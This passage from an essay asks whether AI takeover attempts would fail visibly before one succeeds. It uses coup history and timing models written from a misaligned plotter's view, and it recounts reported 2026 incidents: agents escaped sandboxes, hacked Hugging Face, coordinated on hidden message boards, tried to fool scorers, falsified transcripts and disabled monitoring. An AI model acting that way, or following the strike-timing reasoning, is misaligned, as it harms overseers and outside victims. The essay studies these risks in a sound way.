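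One attempt can also set off others. A plotter facing h = 0.1 plans to wait 5.5 years. Suppose that after two years a rival's failed attempt leads to a crackdown that raises h to 0.5. The best time to strike is now 1.7 years, which has already passed, so the plotter should move at once. titotal expected the same kind of chain reaction. (Whether people would actually crack down is a separate question.)

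The results depend heavily on the shape of p(t). A plotter should keep waiting as long as its chance of success is growing by a larger percentage each year than the hazard rate. The curve above rises fastest at the beginning, which favours early attempts. If the chance instead started at 1 in 1,000 and doubled every year, a continuous growth rate of about 69%, the plotter should wait about ten years even at h = 0.5, until it is almost certain to win. It would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long, but if it did, it would have made no failed attempt that anyone could have seen. Rapidly improving AI might look more like this second case, which is known as the treacherous turn.

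### Successors, failure and the option never to try

The waiting model treats every replacement as a total loss. An AI might mind replacement less if its successor wanted the same things and could continue the plot. If half of the replacements at h = 0.5 produced such successors, the effective hazard rate would be 0.25. The best time to strike would move from 1.7 to 2.9 years, and the chance of success would rise from 29% to 44%. An AI that could protect its goals during training would also have less reason to hurry.

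*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that an early misaligned AI may not be able to count on its successors. Their goals might be quite different from its own, especially if developers changed the training data between models. The early AI could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers had already failed to give it the goals they wanted while working openly.

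The model also assumes that a plotter whose attempt fails is no worse off than one that is quietly replaced. This is unrealistic for a colonel, who might be hanged after a failed coup but retire on a pension if replaced. If failure is as much worse than being replaced as success is better, the best time to strike is later by 5 × ln(2), or about 3.5 years. At h = 0.5, the plotter would wait 5.2 years instead of 1.7 and strike with a 64% chance of success.

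How much an AI would lose by failing depends on its goals. An AI that expects its developers to delete it soon anyway may have little to lose. But if it hopes its successors will take power, it could lose a great deal, because a failed attempt could alert people to them.

A plotter can also decide never to try. Redwood Research imagines a model in 2028, called CoCo-Q, that would like to seize power but knows it has no realistic chance. It mostly does its assigned work, quietly sabotages some safety research and finds security holes that it never uses for an attack. Nobody learns that it is misaligned. Its successor, released nine months later, is much more capable, and its deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover. The story includes the early misaligned system that the hopeful argument requires, but that system gives no warning because it correctly judges that it is too weak to succeed.

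The article proposes that people offer such a system a deal, for example money for a cause it cares about in return for revealing its misalignment and helping to make later models safe. The waiting model suggests roughly how large the reward must be. At h = 0.5, even the best plan succeeds only 12% of the time overall, so a guaranteed reward worth more than about an eighth of victory would be more attractive. Redwood Research considers even weaker systems, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It is difficult to make the offer credible, because the AI would have to reveal itself to people who could take the information and withhold the reward.

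### Caution that grows with ability

In titotal's release model, later systems make better estimates, but every system attacks at the same estimated chance of victory. More capable systems might require better odds, which could change the result a lot.

On the curve that reaches 80% after ten years and then rises more slowly, a system that wanted a 99% chance of winning would have to prepare for almost 29 years. If 1,000 systems all wanted 99% and made errors of the same relative size as before, the most optimistic would attack after about ten years, on average. That would be almost 19 years early by its own standard, but it would still have about an 80% chance of winning.

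titotal replies that not every system would be so cautious. A flawed AI that cared enormously about winning might gamble on a one-in-a-million chance, and one reckless system is enough to produce a failed attempt. This is a good answer if recklessness is spread widely among AI systems. It is less convincing if developers remove impulsive behaviour because it makes a model bad at its job, since that would leave mostly patient plotters.

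*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, says that an AI able to do this would not make clumsy early mistakes, so any warning shot would almost have to come from a "much dumber AI". Weaker systems also fail first in the simulations, which suggest that there may be many of these systems and that some could act before a stronger one exists.

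A system with good judgment in general could still misjudge when to break out. Developers test models on tasks such as programming, and a model can do well on these without learning how to weigh its present goals against those of its future versions. Some capable systems might therefore break out too early, while others wait too long.

Better controls could also delay the first serious attempt. If a company reliably stops weak systems before they can do anything, the first attempt that gets past its defences will come from a stronger system. The company can also learn from each attempt it stops, if its staff recognise it as an attempt.

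None of this helps if capabilities jump from harmless to overwhelming within days. titotal accepts that his argument would fail in that case, because no system would spend long enough at the stage where it is dangerous but beatable. He considers such a jump extremely unlikely.

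## How AI incidents in 2026 came to light

In the most serious AI incident of 2026, AI systems broke into a company's computers, apparently to find out how a test was being marked. Nobody has established that this or any other AI incident that year was an attempt to seize power. But the incidents are useful evidence about warnings, because AI systems did things their developers had not intended, and people then had to notice, work out what had happened and respond.

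Most of the cases involve agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and had intended to keep the models isolated from the internet.

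The trouble had started two months earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On May 8, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that it could not complete without files from the internet. The agent tried to break out and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note asking for a missing file where other agents could read it. More agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden access.

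On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call found that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The mistake was understandable, since a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked the service out, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the stolen access, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests on July 7. The next day agents built a new message board. Like the arrests Mosaddegh ordered in 1953, the repair stopped the attempt that had been found but left the wider problem in place.

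Some of the agents behind the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI trained while the first message board was running, so the model may have learned in training to look for such a board. If so, the failure to act in May made the July attack more likely.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking its internal systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered from these credentials that it was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI made this public on July 21.

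The public therefore knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out. OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out if other agents had not set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI itself.

The California Attorney General gives a different order of events in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own alarm came first. The order matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both versions OpenAI needed information from the victim to make the connection.

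OpenAI thinks the monitoring it uses on its public products would have caught the attack, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted leaving out checks its own researchers considered important.

### What the agents were after

The best evidence about motive is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

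About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used a shared message board. One wrote on finding it, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Some 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and this search led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

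The agents were also well organised. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked ruining their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. The reliability of the transcripts is a bigger concern. Agents had worked on falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of those METR evaluated contained small falsified parts. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read much of the material because it was so long. Still, the transcripts are full of plans to cheat, which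 an agent would be unlikely to invent if it were trying to fool a scorer.

METR looked only at the days around the attack and did not study how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into that question and into whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

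A human plot with 700 active members would almost certainly have had an informer. In OpenAI's account, the evidence came instead from the victim, security alarms and files the agents left behind. We know so much about the agents because they broke Machiavelli's rule against putting anything in writing.

### The other cases

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), dates the earliest of these tests to April. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Meta blamed a configuration error that gave its model access to the internet, but that error alone doesn't explain why the model then hacked somebody.

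Other cases became public only because outsiders found them. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that in early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards openness even when it was unsure that an incident mattered. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under the framework, which OpenAI released almost immediately.

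On September 25 OpenAI said that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) gives two examples. Agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, separately reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

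By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, they include four Australian government bodies. One appears to be Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme.

| Incident | Date of the act | Developer learned | Public learned | Who detected it | What followed |
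|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 of the attack, July 21 of OpenAI's part | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Models shut down, training paused, lawsuit |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic | Some tests and training paused |
| Outside organisation (Meta) | By August | By August | August | Meta | Internal investigation |
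| German wiki (OpenAI) | By early September | Unclear | Early September | Made public by Reuters | Disclosure framework two weeks later |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | By September 25 | September 25 | OpenAI's review; Transluce reported a further attempt | Agencies warned |
| Australian government bodies (OpenAI) | By late September | By September 26 | By early October | OpenAI's review | Organisations notified |
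| Escape during training (OpenAI) | September 20 | Within days | Late September | OpenAI | Training paused until October 1 |

OpenAI caught the September escape within days. In the spring, its staff had seen agents on the internet eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. This suggests its monitoring improved, although we can only compare the escapes that somebody noticed.

Developers detected most of the incidents in the table, but this may reflect their control of the records more than their alertness. The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* notes that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models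 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### How long the responses lasted

OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew it was responsible. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage, and of models derived from it. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

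OpenAI's second pause in training followed the escape of September 20. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives that date, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, probably by mistake. Training resumed on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, but Condon's account dates the decision to pause to September 25, which would make it six.

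Since the pause, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without internet access. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on October 22 METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

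OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a product, which is a larger sacrifice than any other response on record. By mid-November there were reports, described by Inc. Russia, that GPT-6.2 Astra was also late, but OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

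On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. Days earlier, Trump had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Congress is debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

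In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Transluce, access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs of sabotage by the models. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. California wants more than voluntary access and has sued for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

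All the pauses known to have ended did so within weeks, but they gave OpenAI time to make repairs. The company told Condon's news agency that it expects to pause again.

### Incidents missing from the table

California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state claims the company had disclosed only 28 of these. If both numbers are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about. However, both numbers come from one side of a lawsuit, and NPR notes that 80 is more than OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found.

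Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data, so its total of known incidents will probably rise even if its agents never misbehave again. The coup lists grew in the same way when researchers went back to old records. OpenAI's long list therefore doesn't show that its models are worse than those of a company that has searched less.

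The Hugging Face agents were also unusually easy to notice. They attacked a company with its own security staff, and agents in later tests set off alarms at OpenAI. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It was a warning in the sense that people saw it, but how useful such a warning is depends on how closely it resembles the danger. An AI that wanted to stay hidden could have avoided attacking an outside company and setting off alarms.

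Such an AI might also try to disable the monitoring first. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that holds, successors to the systems in the table will be harder to catch.

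## Whether the comparison holds for AI

The case for expecting an AI takeover to fail visibly before one succeeds can borrow from the history of coups. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Successful seizures of power often follow a failed attempt or an exposed plot.
2. This happens because secrets leak, and because plotters misjudge their chances or act in haste.
3. The same causes would affect misaligned AI systems.
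4. People would recognise an AI's early failure as a warning about stronger systems.
5. They would then do enough to stop those stronger systems.

The first premise is acceptable if "often" means about half the time. The rough estimate from the Cline Center's list was 59%, which may be too high because it includes failures in countries where no coup ever succeeded.

The second premise is partly true. A leak ruined the first attempt against Mosaddegh, and Hitler moved early because he feared his rivals. But some failures come first only because many officers in an unstable country attempt coups, and some of them are bad at it. Different men planned Souper's tank attack in Santiago and Pinochet's coup, so the first was not a premature version of the second. This pattern would carry over to AI only if there were many misaligned systems of uneven ability.

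The third premise is the most disputed.

### Would a takeover attempt fail first?

In the blogger titotal's simulations, the most overconfident AI attacked first. The argument applies even if AI systems are generally intelligent, because taking over the world means predicting how billions of people will react, and a plotter can't rehearse this realistically without risking exposure. Even a good forecaster would have a wide margin of error, and if there are many plotters, one bad forecast is enough to alarm people.

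He also expects the number of warnings to depend on how common bad aims are. If nearly every advanced AI has them, there will be plenty of reckless attackers. If hardly any do, there may be no warning, but people will have many well-behaved systems to help them against the rare bad one. (This assumes that the bad one is not much stronger than the rest.)

Other people in AI safety expect the first takeover attempt to succeed even if AI capabilities improve gradually. They argue that if AIs can deceive people and judge whether a takeover would work before they are able to take over, none will try until it is likely to win. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain gets no failed mutiny as a warning.

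The argument is valid, but the mutiny is a poor illustration of it. Mutineers have to recruit other sailors, any of whom may tell the captain. Soldiers who plot together face a similar risk, and their plots are often exposed. The argument works better for an AI that needs no accomplices, but it also depends on the order in which the three abilities arrive, which nobody knows.

A common reply is that warnings will come from smaller deceptions that succeed for a while. An AI running a company might embezzle from it or operate a Ponzi scheme. People deceive each other every day without being able to take over the world, so it would be odd if AI systems waited until they could take over before deceiving anyone. But a theft is usually discovered eventually, and the AI's owners would then shut it down. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have reason to behave, though one with only short-term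 goals might not care what happened afterwards.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the chance of a high-profile warning is big enough to prepare for, without concluding that one is likely. One reason is that developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so a model that expects its goals to change may make a clumsy takeover attempt while it still can. Another is that models are much better at some tasks than others, so one might overlook a skill that a takeover requires. Progress could also stall, which would leave more time for small-scale failures.

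### Accomplices

Human plotters need other people, and this is probably the biggest difference between them and AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a coup most try to join the side they expect to win. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won. They take the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the senior officers, say that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

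Davidson thinks a tenth of the army may be enough for a coup, as long as the rest don't know how many of their colleagues oppose it. But a junta still needs people's cooperation after it takes power. He mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back.

His own concern is that a few people could use AI to seize power. AI systems could do the work of officials and, eventually, soldiers, so plotters would need fewer people who might refuse or inform on them. A misaligned AI acting for itself would benefit in the same way. By the leak formula, an AI that needed no accomplices would avoid most of the risk of exposure that a group of 20 would face.

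Replacing people would also make failures harder to see. Coup leaders have to announce themselves because nobody will follow a new ruler they haven't heard of, and a colonel who has declared victory on the radio can't hide the attempt if it then fails. An AI that controlled its own forces would have no reason to announce anything before it had won.

All this makes early exposure less likely, but AI accomplices may leave more evidence than human ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, wrote tens of thousands of messages. Machines also can't yet do most of the physical work of taking over a country, so an AI that tried soon would have to hire, trick or persuade people, any of whom might talk. The risk of being exposed by human accomplices is therefore greatest for the weakest systems and shrinks as AI takes over more jobs.

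### Fear of punishment or replacement

Fear of punishment gives a colonel a reason to delay a coup or abandon it. Chávez's group conspired for nearly ten years while its members rose through the ranks.

An AI may lose its chance to seize power no matter how well it behaves, and in the waiting model this risk was a reason to strike early. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, another forum post, makes the same argument about an AI whose goals may change in training.

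Commenters on the post raised good objections. One pointed out that an AI too weak to win could instead trade with people, ask for legal rights, or argue publicly for its goals and hope that its writings outlast it. This would reveal early that its values differ from people's, and would be much safer than an attack. Another, titotal, doubted that AI systems will have fixed goals. If they don't, they won't rebel to protect those goals, though he thinks they would also be less likely to want control of the whole world.

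In a middle case, training changes an AI's goals only slightly. The AI might accept a small change in return for a much better chance of success, as a party leader might accept a compromise to win an election.

On balance, fear of replacement makes early exposure more likely for AI than fear of punishment does for people. But this applies only to systems that care about keeping their current goals, and we don't know whether any will.

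### Judging one's own chances

Human plotters often overrate themselves. Louis-Napoleon expected a garrison to follow him because of his surname, and then tried again four years later.

Current AI agents overrate themselves too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked other agents running the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct.

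| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods tested, 62% of predictions about failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of predictions about successful tasks put it below 30%. Agents that checked on the work in progress often lost confidence as it went on, but by about the same amount whether it was going to succeed or fail. A plotter with this habit might be as likely to call off a good plan as a bad one.

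The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When asked before the work began whether a task would succeed, all three gave the same answer in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. This is some evidence of the shared errors that would weaken titotal's argument, although most of these errors were overoptimistic, which makes early failures more likely.

Overconfidence may be easy to reduce. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that they rated highly fell from 72% to 45%. An AI could give itself the same instruction before carrying out a plan. (For GPT-5.2 Codex, this only lowered all its estimates by about the same amount, without making it better at telling good work from bad.)

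A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to be quite rational. If he is right, badly calibrated systems will be too weak to pose a real threat, though they could still alarm people. For now, AI's poor judgement makes early exposure more likely. But developers are trying to remove that flaw, so it is a less dependable protection than human overconfidence, which has lasted through centuries of failed coups.

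### Learning from earlier failures

Hitler changed his method after the Munich putsch failed, while Aydemir tried the same method twice, but both men remembered their first failure. A developer can delete an AI that fails, and its successor will have no information about the attempt unless somebody trains it on the records.

AI systems can learn from a failure in other ways, though. News reports about it may end up in the text that future models are trained on, as may published histories of coups. A model can also learn within a single task. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down jobs because it became more cautious about risk, but it still overestimated its chances and got no better at predicting which jobs it could do. An AI like this might stay hidden even if it thought it had a good chance of winning.

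Retraining a model when it misbehaves may remove only the kinds of misbehaviour that its developers notice. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* criticizes companies for usually retraining a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Suppose a company retrains a model whenever it catches the model breaking out of a test, but misses one escape in ten. Training then discourages the kinds of escape that the company notices, but not the others. A purge can cause the same problem in an army if the officers who remain are the ones who were better at hiding their views.

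Learning from failed attempts can't prevent the first failure, but it makes repeated failures rarer. Defenders learn too, and they can use records of an AI's actions, while governments have no such record of what a colonel is thinking. Overall, learning probably makes exposure somewhat less likely after the first incident.

### How fast strength grows between attempts

An army is about as strong two years after a failed coup as it was before, so a general who defeated one attempt knows roughly what the next will involve. In Niger, the weapons and soldiers hardly changed in the 28 months between the 2021 attack on the palace and Tchiani's coup.

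Kaddour and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled every seven months for six years. METR's newer measurements show faster growth. Even at the older rate, after four doublings in 28 months, agents could complete tasks 16 times as long. A defence that stopped the first system might be useless against one that had improved this much, although task length doesn't directly measure the ability to overthrow a government.

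Fast growth also shortens the period in which AI is dangerous enough to alarm people but still weak enough to lose. Companies do release more models when growth is fast, and each release is another opportunity for a clumsy attempt. On balance, I still expect fast growth to make it less likely that exposure comes in time, because people need months or years to investigate a failure and agree on a response.

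Of these five differences, the two that favour early exposure, poor judgement and fear of replacement, apply best to weak systems, as does the need for human help. More capable systems would probably judge their chances better and might be able to protect their goals. Any warnings will therefore probably come early, from systems that don't seem capable of taking power.

### Weak and strong warning shots

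People who disagree about whether there will be warning shots often mean different things by the term. A strong warning shot is a failed AI takeover attempt, and a weak one is a lesser harm or deception, such as the company manager's embezzlement. Some people count only harm done by an AI in real use, while others include bad behaviour that researchers find in a laboratory. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* notes that people also sometimes use the term for any warning sign.

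*Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as any public display of misalignment that doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Two readers later commented that the Hugging Face incident fitted this definition. That seems right, and it shows how broad the definition is, because the agents were trying to understand how a test was being marked.

Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which kind of warning shot they mean. Someone can consistently expect many weak warning shots and no strong one. People still disagree about whether weak ones would prompt enough caution. Those who doubt it expect a weak warning to make people slightly more cautious and a failed takeover to make them much more so. Others think a serious enough crime by an AI would frighten people almost as much as a failed takeover.

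Some warnings before coups were weak too. The South Korean officers' protest of 1960 led only to two discharges, while Souper's attack in Chile led Allende to ask for emergency powers. The stronger warning produced the more serious response, although neither government survived.

The AI incidents of 2026 were weak warning shots by this standard, and companies responded with weeks-long pauses, better monitoring and one cancelled release. This was more than a little extra caution, but far less than a halt to developing stronger systems.

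### When failure reassures people

A clumsy failure might make people less worried. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and people ridiculed him. The supplement's page *The Lemoine Effect* describes one way such episodes could reduce concern. It argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm first, before the technology justifies it, and other people correctly dismiss the claim. Later the technology improves, but by then everyone has got used to thinking that only cranks worry about it.

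The supplement adds that there may be no clear moment to start worrying, because the damage from AI does not grow in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence. Models have already tried to escape in contrived laboratory tests, so it will not be news when a later model tries a little harder.

titotal accepts that the first attack might be so feeble that people relax. He thinks this would only be a problem if there were few rogue systems. If a second attack followed that was slightly stronger, and then a third, he can't see how people would fail to notice the pattern.

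Governments' responses to coup plots give some support to both sides. German conservatives thought they could control Hitler, who had bungled a putsch. But in Seoul, Chang Myon heard many reports of plots and stopped taking them seriously, so a long series of warnings can also make people less attentive. titotal's reply works best if each attack is plainly worse than the last and follows it closely, and less well if the attacks are spread out and each is only slightly worse than what people have come to accept.

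People may also notice a failure and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a hypothetical case from the supplement, a terrorist tricks an AI into helping him make a biological weapon. The company could say that the AI wasn't clever enough to see through the trick, and that the solution is to build a smarter one. Companies' explanations of real incidents, such as Meta's configuration error, may be accurate and still draw attention away from the model's behaviour.

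### From warning to action

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, lists what a warning shot would need to lead to effective action. It would have to happen early enough, make a strong impression, come suddenly and surprise people. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody would need a workable policy ready.

The post applies these conditions to several possible disasters. A pandemic that began with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and AI might then help develop the vaccine. Governments would probably respond by buying more AI. The post also compares two real cyberattacks that didn't rely on AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security community remembers it. The 2021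 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but it caused petrol shortages and panic buying and got the White House involved.

The post supports an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI and is meant to persuade people not to wait for a disaster, which may bias it towards pessimism about warnings. Its conditions are still sensible, and they show a weakness in the comparison with coups, because a failed coup meets nearly all of them. Tanks outside the palace are sudden and frightening, everybody knows who sent them, and the president knows how to have the plotters arrested. He also has a strong reason to prevent another attempt, because it might kill him. By contrast, an AI company that has just had an incident still expects to make money from its next model.

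Governments that survive coups have stronger motives to act than most people would have after an AI incident, yet they often fail to prevent the next coup.

Learning from a disaster depends as much on understanding its cause as on motive. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Apollo 1, the American spacecraft that caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, killing its crew of three. NASA's engineers understood every part of the craft well enough to identify the probable causes, including damaged wiring, a leaking coolant line and an atmosphere of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. The supplement argues that AI developers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to its causes in this way, so they would learn less from a disaster.

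The supplement's other example is COVID-19. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the supplement argues that even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban the most dangerous virus research. As of August 2025, such research continued in much of the world. The supplement treats the case for a ban as more clear-cut than it is, since some virologists defend the research, but it is right that even a shock as large as the pandemic did not end the dispute.

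*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a small disaster will not bring the AI safety movement easy support. It says that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone," meaning that somebody also has to do the political work. This fits what happened in Burkina Faso in 2015, where plans for an elected government already existed when the presidential guard's coup failed, and the interim authorities used the failure to dissolve the guard.

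Some decision-makers have said that evidence would change their minds. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" might one day justify much more significant action. The post therefore suggests deciding in advance how to respond to particular events, before panic or commercial interests can influence the decision.

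### What prevention is worth

A short calculation shows how much depends on how people respond to a failure. Suppose each attempt or exposed plot ends in a takeover with probability s. If it fails, people prevent further attempts for good with probability r. Otherwise, another attempt or exposed plot follows with the same odds.

The first event succeeds with probability s. To reach a second one, the first must fail and prevention must fail too, which has a probability of (1 − s)(1 − r). Adding up the chances of success at the first event, the second, and so on gives the chance that a takeover eventually succeeds:

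s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − r))

On the Cline Center's list, 41% of events were successful coups. If each plot has that chance of success (s = 0.41), and r is the chance that a failure prevents all later plots, the chance of an eventual takeover is 87% when r is 0.1 and 58% when r is 0.5. Even if the first failure always prevented later plots, the chance would still be 41%, because there is no failure to learn from when the first plot succeeds.

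A first AI takeover attempt would probably be much less likely to succeed than a typical coup, but s would rise over time as AI became more capable. The last row of the table assumes that s starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt, which makes the eighth certain to succeed.

| Chance of success at each event (s) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 87% | 58% | 44% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 11% |
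| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 1%, doubling each time | 59% | 6% | 1% |

AI's improvement hardly matters if people usually respond well, because they will probably stop the danger after one or two weak takeover attempts. But if they respond well only one time in ten, improvement raises the chance of a takeover from 9% to 59%.

Nobody has measured r, for coups or for AI. The formula also leaves out prevention that doesn't depend on a failure, and it treats every response as complete or worthless, though most real responses are partial. OpenAI's pauses were not lasting prevention, but its repairs may have made the next escape harder, which would lower s. Suppose the repairs after each failure halve the next system's chance of success, while that system's greater ability doubles it. Then s stays at 1%, and the chance of an eventual takeover at r = 0.1 is again 9%. For this to happen, the repairs have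 to work against a stronger system that nobody has yet tested, not only against the one that failed.
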